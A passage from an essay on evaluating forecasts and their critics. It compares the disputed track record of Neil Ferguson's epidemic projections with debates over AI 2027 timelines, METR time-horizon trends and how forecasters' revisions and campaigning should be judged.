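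He also doubts that AI explains most of the acceleration. METR ruled out larger training runs as a major cause, but not more compute for experiments. Tadepalli cites a model in which experimental compute at twice its trend level makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI. Doubling experimental compute in Cotra's formula gives 1.2 to 1.3. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to give them more compute, so the two causes probably grew together.

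His other main criticism is of the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. He calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3. However, OpenAI's researchers were comparing current AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI, so their answer leaves out whatever help the older model already gave, which weakens the comparison.

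Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, which caught up with its rivals in public models even though its own figures on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. Catching up should have been difficult if AI's help with research decided who was ahead. He accepts that DeepMind may still trail in unreleased models.

Together, these objections weaken the case for superintelligence in 2027 more than the case for a superhuman AI researcher. Two of the group's simple methods extrapolate the recent pace, whatever its cause, and still give dates in the second half of 2027. But if the faster pace came from a one-time increase in computing power, there is less reason to expect it to continue.

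### The latest time horizons

Ten days after the group's update, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which found that the 50% time horizon of public AI models was doubling about every 3.6 months. That horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

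Progress is less impressive where the answers can't be checked. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is closer to these tasks than to the ones behind the 27-hour figure.

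The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which equals about four months of progress at the current pace. Fithian used scoring rules like those above to test a different way of estimating horizons and found that it predicted AI's successes and failures better. Anyone who scores a horizon forecast should therefore fix the task set and the method in advance.

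METR's new figure of 27 hours also allows an early check on one public revision. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% interval of 15 to 40. In March, after the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra called this forecast far too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. The new figure is inside the January interval. The comparison isn't exact, because METR has changed its tasks and the year isn't over, but so far the January forecast looks better than the March one. The 12-hour estimate had a wide interval, so it was weak evidence for such a large change.

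### When revision shows learning

Forecasters should revise their forecasts when they learn something, so frequent revision is not a fault in itself. But forecasters who use evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If they expect to move a date earlier next month, they already have a reason to move it now. Tadepalli finds people's reactions to the recent evidence "suspiciously asymmetric". A forecaster who responds to alarming news but not to reassuring news will drift towards alarm whatever happens, which makes the direction of their revisions predictable.

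The size of revisions can also be tested. For a yes-or-no event with probability p, uncertainty can be measured as p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at even odds and zero at certainty. If a forecaster handles evidence correctly, the squared revisions will on average add up to the fall in uncertainty. For example, someone at 50% who is equally likely to move to 80% or 20% will make a revision of 0.3. Its square is 0.09, which equals the fall in uncertainty from 0.25 to 0.16.

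With Lifland's inputs, the original model gave about a 55% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, and the corrected model gave 30%. In November 2026 he thought that an even more capable AI was likely by the end of 2027. If "likely" means 60%, the squared revisions add up to about 0.15, while uncertainty has fallen by less than 0.01, so the forecast has moved a lot with little gain in certainty. A good forecaster could have such a history through bad luck, especially over so few revisions. But the first revision came from mistakes in the model rather than news about AI, which suggests the model was weak.

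A stronger test of a revision is whether the new version predicts better. IHME discarded its method twice in about two months, which looked bad at the time, but the Hub's scores later showed that its new model beat the baseline. To make the same test possible, AI forecasters should keep old forecasts online, record whether each change reflects new data, a corrected error or a changed definition, and predict something that outsiders will measure within months.

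METR's trend provides a baseline for the November forecast. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, it will reach about 86 hours by late May 2027. If AI is speeding up AI research as much as Lifland and colleagues believe, the horizon on the same tasks should be longer, and they could publish now how much longer they expect it to be.

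## Tell fair criticism from partisan criticism

Opponents of a forecast can quote every miss and correction that its authors publish. Some of those opponents have political motives, but a politically motivated critic can still be right. When Howdon and Heneghan compared the chart of 4,000 deaths a day with recorded deaths, their views on lockdown had no bearing on whether the numbers matched. Readers can judge a criticism without knowing the critic's side by asking five questions:

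- Does the critic name a particular assumption or error?
- Does the critic show how much it changes the result?
- Does the critic quote the claim as its author made it, with its range and conditions?
- Does the critic hold welcome numbers to the same standard?
- Does the critic correct their own mistakes?

An error shown to affect a forecast is a reason to change the forecast, even if the critic behaves badly in every other way. If a critic misquotes or applies double standards, that is a reason to check their work before relying on it.

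Many people judge criticism by the critic's party rather than the argument, which may be why Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models lowered trust more than Republican criticism in Kreps and Kriner's experiments. This is partly reasonable, because criticism from an unlikely source is more informative. But people who rely on party will tend to dismiss sound criticism from the expected side and accept weak criticism from the other.

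### Ferguson's "failed predictions"

In May 2020 the science writer Matt Ridley and the Conservative MP David Davis wrote in the *Daily Telegraph* that Neil Ferguson had a poor track record. They said he had forecast 65,000 deaths from swine flu, up to 136,000 from mad cow disease and 200 million from bird flu, when each actual toll was in the hundreds. *A Note on a Media Version of Neil Ferguson's "Track Record"* (2020), a post on the blog Bartholomew's Notes, traced the figures to their sources. National Review, an American conservative magazine, printed a similar list. The Ferret, a Scottish news site, checked a version spreading on social media.

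| | As critics quoted it | As first stated | Condition for the high figure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mad cow disease, 2000 | Up to 136,000 deaths | 63 to 136,000 cases | The human disease can take up to 60 years to appear | 178 British deaths since 1995 |
| Mad cow disease, 2002 | Up to 150,000 deaths from beef | 50 to 50,000 deaths from cattle, or up to 150,000 with sheep | The disease has spread widely among sheep | As above |
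| Bird flu, 2005 | 200 million deaths | "around 200 million people probably" | A human pandemic as deadly as that of 1918 | No such pandemic; 455 deaths worldwide |
| Swine flu, 2009 | 65,000 deaths | A worst case of 65,000 British deaths | The pessimistic planning assumptions hold | 457 British deaths |

### Mad cow disease

Ridley and Davis quoted only the top of a wide range of estimates for variant CJD, a fatal brain disease that people can get from eating meat infected with mad cow disease (BSE). In 2000 nobody knew how long variant CJD took to appear. If it took less than 20 years, the deaths so far implied several hundred cases in all. If it could take 60 years, the total might reach 136,000. Ferguson said at the time that so long a delay would be unusual but that nobody could rule it out. Ingham (2003), reporting for Agence France-Presse, attributed the wide range to how little epidemiologists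 knew.

In *Estimating the human health risk from possible BSE infection of the British sheep flock*, which is where the 150,000 figure comes from, Ferguson, Ghani and colleagues (2002) gave a 95% interval of 50 to 50,000 future deaths by 2080 from eating infected cattle. The paper's best-fitting estimates were mostly between 100 and 1,000 deaths, but the model fitted almost as well with any total below 10,000.

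They then asked what would happen if sheep had caught BSE from contaminated feed. Scientists had tested the brains of only 180 sheep with scrapie, a related disease, and found no BSE. This was weak reassurance, because if 2% of such sheep had BSE, there would still be a 2.6% chance (0.98 multiplied by itself 180 times) of finding none in a sample that size. Ferguson and colleagues therefore explored three scenarios, and stated that they were not estimating the probability that sheep had BSE. In the worst scenario, the disease spread within and between flocks. Even then, the upper limit was 70,000 deaths if an infected sheep was as infectious as an infected cow, and it reached 150,000 only if the sheep was ten times as infectious.

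National Review's list attributes the 150,000 deaths to beef, omitting the condition that produced the number. The Spectator Australia's *Guest notes* does better at first, because it gives the 50,000 and quotes the sentence about the higher figure. But it replaces the words "ovine BSE", meaning BSE in sheep, with an ellipsis. It also blames the prediction for the slaughter of thousands of cattle, although the paper's proposals were about sheep. It then cites the veterinary epidemiologist Michael Thrusfield, whose criticism, according to Bartholomew's Notes, was about Ferguson's work on foot-and-mouth disease.

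News coverage led with the alarming figure from the beginning. *CJD from sheep could kill thousands* (2002), on the farming news site FWi, opened with "up to 150,000" but included the condition about sheep in the same sentence. Later writers repeated the number without the condition.

Some of the 178 deaths since 1995 came before the period that the 2002 interval covers, so the comparable number is smaller and close to the bottom of the interval. The comparison isn't final, since the interval runs to 2080. The model also covered only the 40% of people with the genetic type found in every case up to 2002. Roberts, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK*, report no new British cases since 2016 but still regard the risk to people with other genetic types as uncertain.

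The lists' criticism of the range's width is fair. A forecast of 50 to 50,000 deaths is hard to prove wrong, and it barely helps a health minister decide how many hospital beds to prepare. In May 2003 the Imperial researchers lowered the range of future deaths to between 40 and 540, according to FoodNavigator's *vCJD research uncovers new findings* (2003). If the final count falls inside both ranges, the later one's interval score will be about a hundred times better, because it is about a hundredth as wide.

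Yet one useful result in the 2002 paper didn't depend on the death toll. In all three sheep scenarios, banning the riskiest tissues and setting an age limit for slaughter would together have cut the risk from sheep by at least 80%. The estimate also calmed fears when it appeared, according to a *Guardian* profile that Bartholomew's Notes quotes. Some people were then predicting two million infections and wanted the health service to prepare for them.

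### Bird flu

Ferguson's figure of around 200 million bird flu deaths came from mental arithmetic in a 2005 interview with *The Guardian*. He said that about 40 million people had died in the 1918 influenza pandemic and that the world now had six times as many people. For 200 million to die, the H5N1 virus would have had to start spreading easily between people and be as deadly as the 1918 strain. It did neither, so the 455 deaths don't test the calculation. They would count against a forecast that such a pandemic was likely, but he gave no probability in the quoted remarks. In *Well-founded fears of some fowl times yet to come*, a book review published the following January, Ferguson (2006) argued that a pandemic might not come immediately but that nobody should be complacent.

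A careful critic could have found a real mistake in the interview. The world's population grew from about 1.8 billion in 1918 to 6.5 billion in 2005, which is a factor of 3.6, not the six used in the interview. The same method should have given about 145 million deaths.

National Review says Ferguson predicted up to 150 million deaths, but that number may be someone else's. David Nabarro, who coordinated the United Nations' work on influenza, told the BBC in 2005 that deaths could range from 5 million to 150 million. The World Health Organization distanced itself from that range the same week and gave its own estimate of 2 million to 7.4 million, according to a BBC story reproduced in a University of Oxford teaching handout, *3rd Year Week 2 MT05*. Ferguson's estimate was high, but others were higher. The Independent reported that scientists' figures ran from under 2 million to 360 million.

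Critics in 2020 used the bird flu figure to cast doubt on CovidSim, which descends from a model Ferguson was developing in 2005. The figure can't support that conclusion. Ferguson said in a statement to the public inquiry that his influenza simulations of those years estimated infections but not deaths, because nobody knew how lethal a future virus would be. Critics of that simulation have to examine its inputs, and some have. Trust the Evidence's *Here comes the Bird F Word* traced the 2005 model's figure for how well antiviral drugs work to a conference abstract that cited another modelling paper. That complaint concerns a specific input, and anyone with the model could check how much it matters by trying a lower figure.

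### Swine flu

On 16 July 2009, when about 30 people in Britain had died of swine flu, England's chief medical officer, Liam Donaldson, told journalists that the reasonable worst case was 65,000 deaths. Deirdre Hine, a former chief medical officer for Wales, reviewed the government's response in *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (2010). She found that Donaldson had taken great care to explain that the figure was for planning, and that some journalists had reported it responsibly. Even so, the impression spread that the government was predicting 65,000 deaths.

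National Review quoted the figure of 65,000 deaths fairly. It kept the words "reasonable worst-case scenario" and described the number as a government estimate based on Ferguson's advice. Ridley and Davis wrote that Ferguson had predicted 65,000 deaths, which is unfair because the figure was a worst case. Ferguson also wasn't the main modeller in 2009. By his own account, the Health Protection Agency led the modelling, while Imperial and two other universities supplied second opinions.

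The lists leave out the later modelling, which Hine found to be "extremely accurate" once there were enough data, from the end of the first wave. The government never used those later forecasts in public because it was still concentrating on planning assumptions, so people heard the worst-case figure but not the more accurate ones.

### What the lists got right

The critics were right that worst cases mislead people, and the swine flu record supports them better than they seem to have realised. Donaldson later told a parliamentary committee that his own rough calculation had suggested no more than a thousand deaths, but he felt he could hardly dissent from the agreed figure. When MPs discussed his evidence in September 2011, Gavin Barwell thought it a real cause for concern that the chief medical officer had presented a number he didn't believe (Parallel Parliament's *Scientific Advice (Emergencies)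 Debate* (2011)).

The number was also out of date. Ferguson told the same committee that the government took three to four weeks to approve a new worst case. He added that the word "reasonable" was subjective, and Andrew Miller, the committee's chair, gave an example. Planners had assumed that a pandemic would kill 2% of those infected, as in 1918, although bird flu had killed a far higher share of known cases. They chose 2% partly because the health service couldn't have planned for anything worse, according to Parallel Parliament's record of the debate. The committee objected that the worst case should rest on the best evidence, not on what the government could afford to prepare for.

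Some of the people Hine interviewed made a more mathematical objection, that planners had taken the most pessimistic value of every input. If a worst case depends on four independent inputs, each with a one-in-ten chance of being as bad as assumed, the chance that all four are that bad is one in 10,000. Hine concluded that the phrase "reasonable worst case" makes such an outcome sound fairly likely when it usually isn't.

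In 2020 the same phrase may have had the opposite effect, by making Imperial's early estimate of the fatality rate look unlikely. Ferguson himself now criticises the practice. He told the inquiry that worst cases encourage tunnel vision and may lead officials to think that reality is unlikely to be as bad. He would prefer a set of scenarios covering both mild and severe outbreaks, each with several possible responses prepared in advance.

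None of this shows that Ferguson's forecasts were biased upwards. The top of a well-calibrated 95% range should be higher than the outcome about 39 times out of 40, so quoting only the tops of the ranges would produce a list of "failed predictions" for even a perfectly calibrated forecaster. A fair test would compare all of Ferguson's central estimates with what happened, including those that were too low, such as Report 9's R0. It would also include occasions when he was less worried than others. For example, he told the inquiry in 2023 that parts of the response to the 2016 Zika epidemic had seemed disproportionate to him, although this was a recollection and not a forecast made at the time.

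Ferguson's defenders didn't always meet the standard either. The Ferret rated the social media list false, and rightly found no evidence for its claim that he had predicted 150,000 human deaths from foot-and-mouth disease. But it described the range of 50 to 50,000 as an estimate of deaths from BSE in sheep, when that range covered only cattle, and it didn't mention the 150,000 figure that did involve sheep. Bartholomew's Notes repeated a scientist's claim that CovidSim's varying results were to be expected from a model that includes chance, but chance doesn't explain the bug that the Edinburgh team found.

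### The lockdown breach

Ferguson stepped down as a government adviser in May 2020 after breaking the lockdown rules. The public had reason to be angry, because he had helped make the case for restrictions that other people were obeying despite great hardship. His breach may also have made some people less willing to follow the rules.

Ferguson's breach of lockdown rules is not evidence about the model, because the final-size equation gives about half a million deaths whoever solves it. The breach also doesn't show that he disbelieved his own projections. They described what would happen if a whole country carried on as normal, and a person could, selfishly but without inconsistency, believe them and still think that one private meeting would do little harm.

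A forecaster's character matters more when nobody can check the work. If an estimate rests on private data or personal judgment, readers have to trust that the forecaster reported both honestly. Even then, the relevant evidence is how the forecaster has handled data and mistakes before. Publishing the code and inputs lets other people check the forecast and vouch for it, which protects its credibility if the forecaster is disgraced.

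### How titotal and the forecasters behaved

The dispute over *AI 2027*'s timeline models went much better than the dispute over Ferguson's record. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes AI risk very seriously, praised the critic, titotal, for giving the forecasters a chance to respond before publication, warning readers that the critique might contain errors, and sharing the code behind its graphs.

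Titotal's critique does well on most of the five questions. Titotal named particular faults, showed with graphs and reruns how they affected the results, and withdrew the mistaken accusation about the hand-set dates. The forecasters' $500 payment came after the critique was public, so it can't have softened the criticism.

The critique is weaker on even-handedness. Mowshowitz noticed that it tended to present uncertainty as a reason to think the forecast too aggressive, when better ranges would also have allowed for earlier dates. He is right, because a model with too little uncertainty understates the chance of both earlier and later dates. AI progress in 2026 was also faster than most forecasters had expected.

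Mowshowitz objected mainly to the title, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. He thought that titotal could have left out "bad" without hiding the disagreement, and that the insults at the beginning and end didn't match the constructive work in between. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, defended the word, arguing that many people read only the title and that titotal wanted to tell them that a prestigious model didn't deserve its prestige. Mowshowitz replied that this might be the best way to lower a work's status, but that he had hoped for a different goal.

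Both have a point, but the word matters less than whether the text supports it. Fixing the faults moved the forecast's median by more than two years, so "bad" is a harsh but defensible description of the model. It would have been unfair to the people who built it or to the view that powerful AI may come soon, which the critique did not disprove. The title of the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast went further beyond its text than titotal's did, so any objection to titotal's title applies to that one too.

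Mowshowitz strayed from the argument when he listed headlines from titotal's blog, including a tagline about "debunking singularity nerds". He wrote that he wasn't accusing titotal of having an axe to grind, "but it is what it is". Readers can see from the list which side titotal is on, but it doesn't help them decide whether the growth parameter needed a range. Mowshowitz agreed with titotal on that question.

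Mowshowitz and titotal, a physicist, disagreed more deeply about how good a model must be before anyone uses it. Mowshowitz thought titotal was holding the forecast to the standards of physics. He argued that people have to make decisions about AI anyway, and that an explicit estimate with its reasons helps them more than no estimate. That argument is sound, but it supports publishing a rough model with wide ranges, and titotal complained that the ranges were missing. Mowshowitz added that nobody had offered a better forecast, but a critic doesn't need one to show that a calculation contains a mistake.

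### How other people used the forecasts

The economist Tyler Cowen pointed his readers to titotal's critique under the title "Modeling errors in AI doom circles". He had long argued that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling", and saw the episode as vindication. The errors were real, but the title attributed one model's mistakes to everybody who worries about AI catastrophe. The model estimated when a superhuman coder would arrive, and Carlsmith's estimate of the risk of catastrophe, for example, doesn't use it.

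The errors don't show that journal review is the remedy either. Mowshowitz answered that the public exchange was itself peer review, and fast, since titotal found the faults within about two months. Journal review might have caught them before publication, but it isn't reliable. *Nature* published Imperial's disputed estimate of 3.1 million averted deaths. Cowen has a better case on timing. More than a hundred people commented on *AI 2027* in advance, and the faults remained, so the project would have gained from asking someone to check the code line by line before millions of people heard the result. Titotal at first planned to ignore the forecast and wait for it to fail, and examined it only because it kept spreading, including through a YouTube video with millions of views. A less popular forecast with the same bugs might never have been checked so carefully.

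Careless quotation can also make AI seem more alarming, as when Scripps News reported METR's estimate for Anthropic without its range. This fails the same test as quoting only the top of Ferguson's ranges. Such quotation can serve a commercial interest, because the fast progress that worries the public may attract investors.

### Forecasters who campaign

The AI Futures Project published its November 2026 forecast and its policy demands in the same post. After predicting that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, Lifland and colleagues call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow frontier AI development. They would like an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Their reasons are that companies are not on track to make such an AI safe, and that China could probably steal the method for training it and perhaps the AI itself.

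Campaigning could bias the forecast without anyone being dishonest. In the group's uplift model, changing one disputed input moves the milestone from September 2027 to April 2030. Someone who wants governments to act soon may find the evidence for the earlier date more convincing and look harder for mistakes in results that point to the later one. A campaigner also loses influence by announcing that there is more time. Even if the forecasters resist these pressures, readers who oppose a pause have a reason to dismiss the numbers, just as many opponents of lockdown dismissed Report 9.

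There is some evidence against a strong bias. The group moved its dates later during 2025, after paying people to find its mistakes, and published those dates even though they made its cause look less urgent. In the November post, it also invites corrections and includes methods that point to 2028. But it based its new dates largely on one outside estimate that had been very unlikely under its own model. Bias would be easier to rule out if the group had shown that it would give equally surprising good news the same weight.

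Silence can also do harm. In 2009 Donaldson kept quiet about his own expectation out of respect for the agreed figure, so the public didn't hear the most accurate number available. Forecasters who believe that a disaster is likely, and who have thought about how to prevent it, would withhold something useful if they published only a date. They would also still have their opinions, which are harder for readers to allow for when hidden. A reader who knows that the forecasters want a pause can look for signs of that preference in the inputs.

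Britain tries to avoid the problem by dividing the work, with scientists on SAGE advising and ministers and their departments making policy. Ferguson told the inquiry that maintaining this division has caused tension since SAGE began. Modellers can't compare policies without discussing them, and the advisers on foot-and-mouth disease in 2001, before the division existed, often considered practical measures in detail. Ferguson accepts that what counts as an overreaction will always be a political judgment, but he thinks researchers should work out the harm from acting too early and from waiting too long, so that politicians can compare them.

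AI forecasters could follow the same approach and still campaign for a pause. The case for a pause depends on several claims that the timeline model doesn't address, such as whether companies can make the AI safe in time and whether rivals would also stop. People who accept the 2027 date could disagree about all of these. The forecasters should therefore present the forecast separately from the recommendation. They should also invite an opponent of a pause to choose the model's inputs, then publish the resulting dates beside their own.

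It could also state in advance what evidence would make it withdraw the call, such as time horizons in May 2027 that don't exceed METR's existing trend. Readers could then see whether it bases the campaign on the forecast or adjusts the forecast to suit the campaign.
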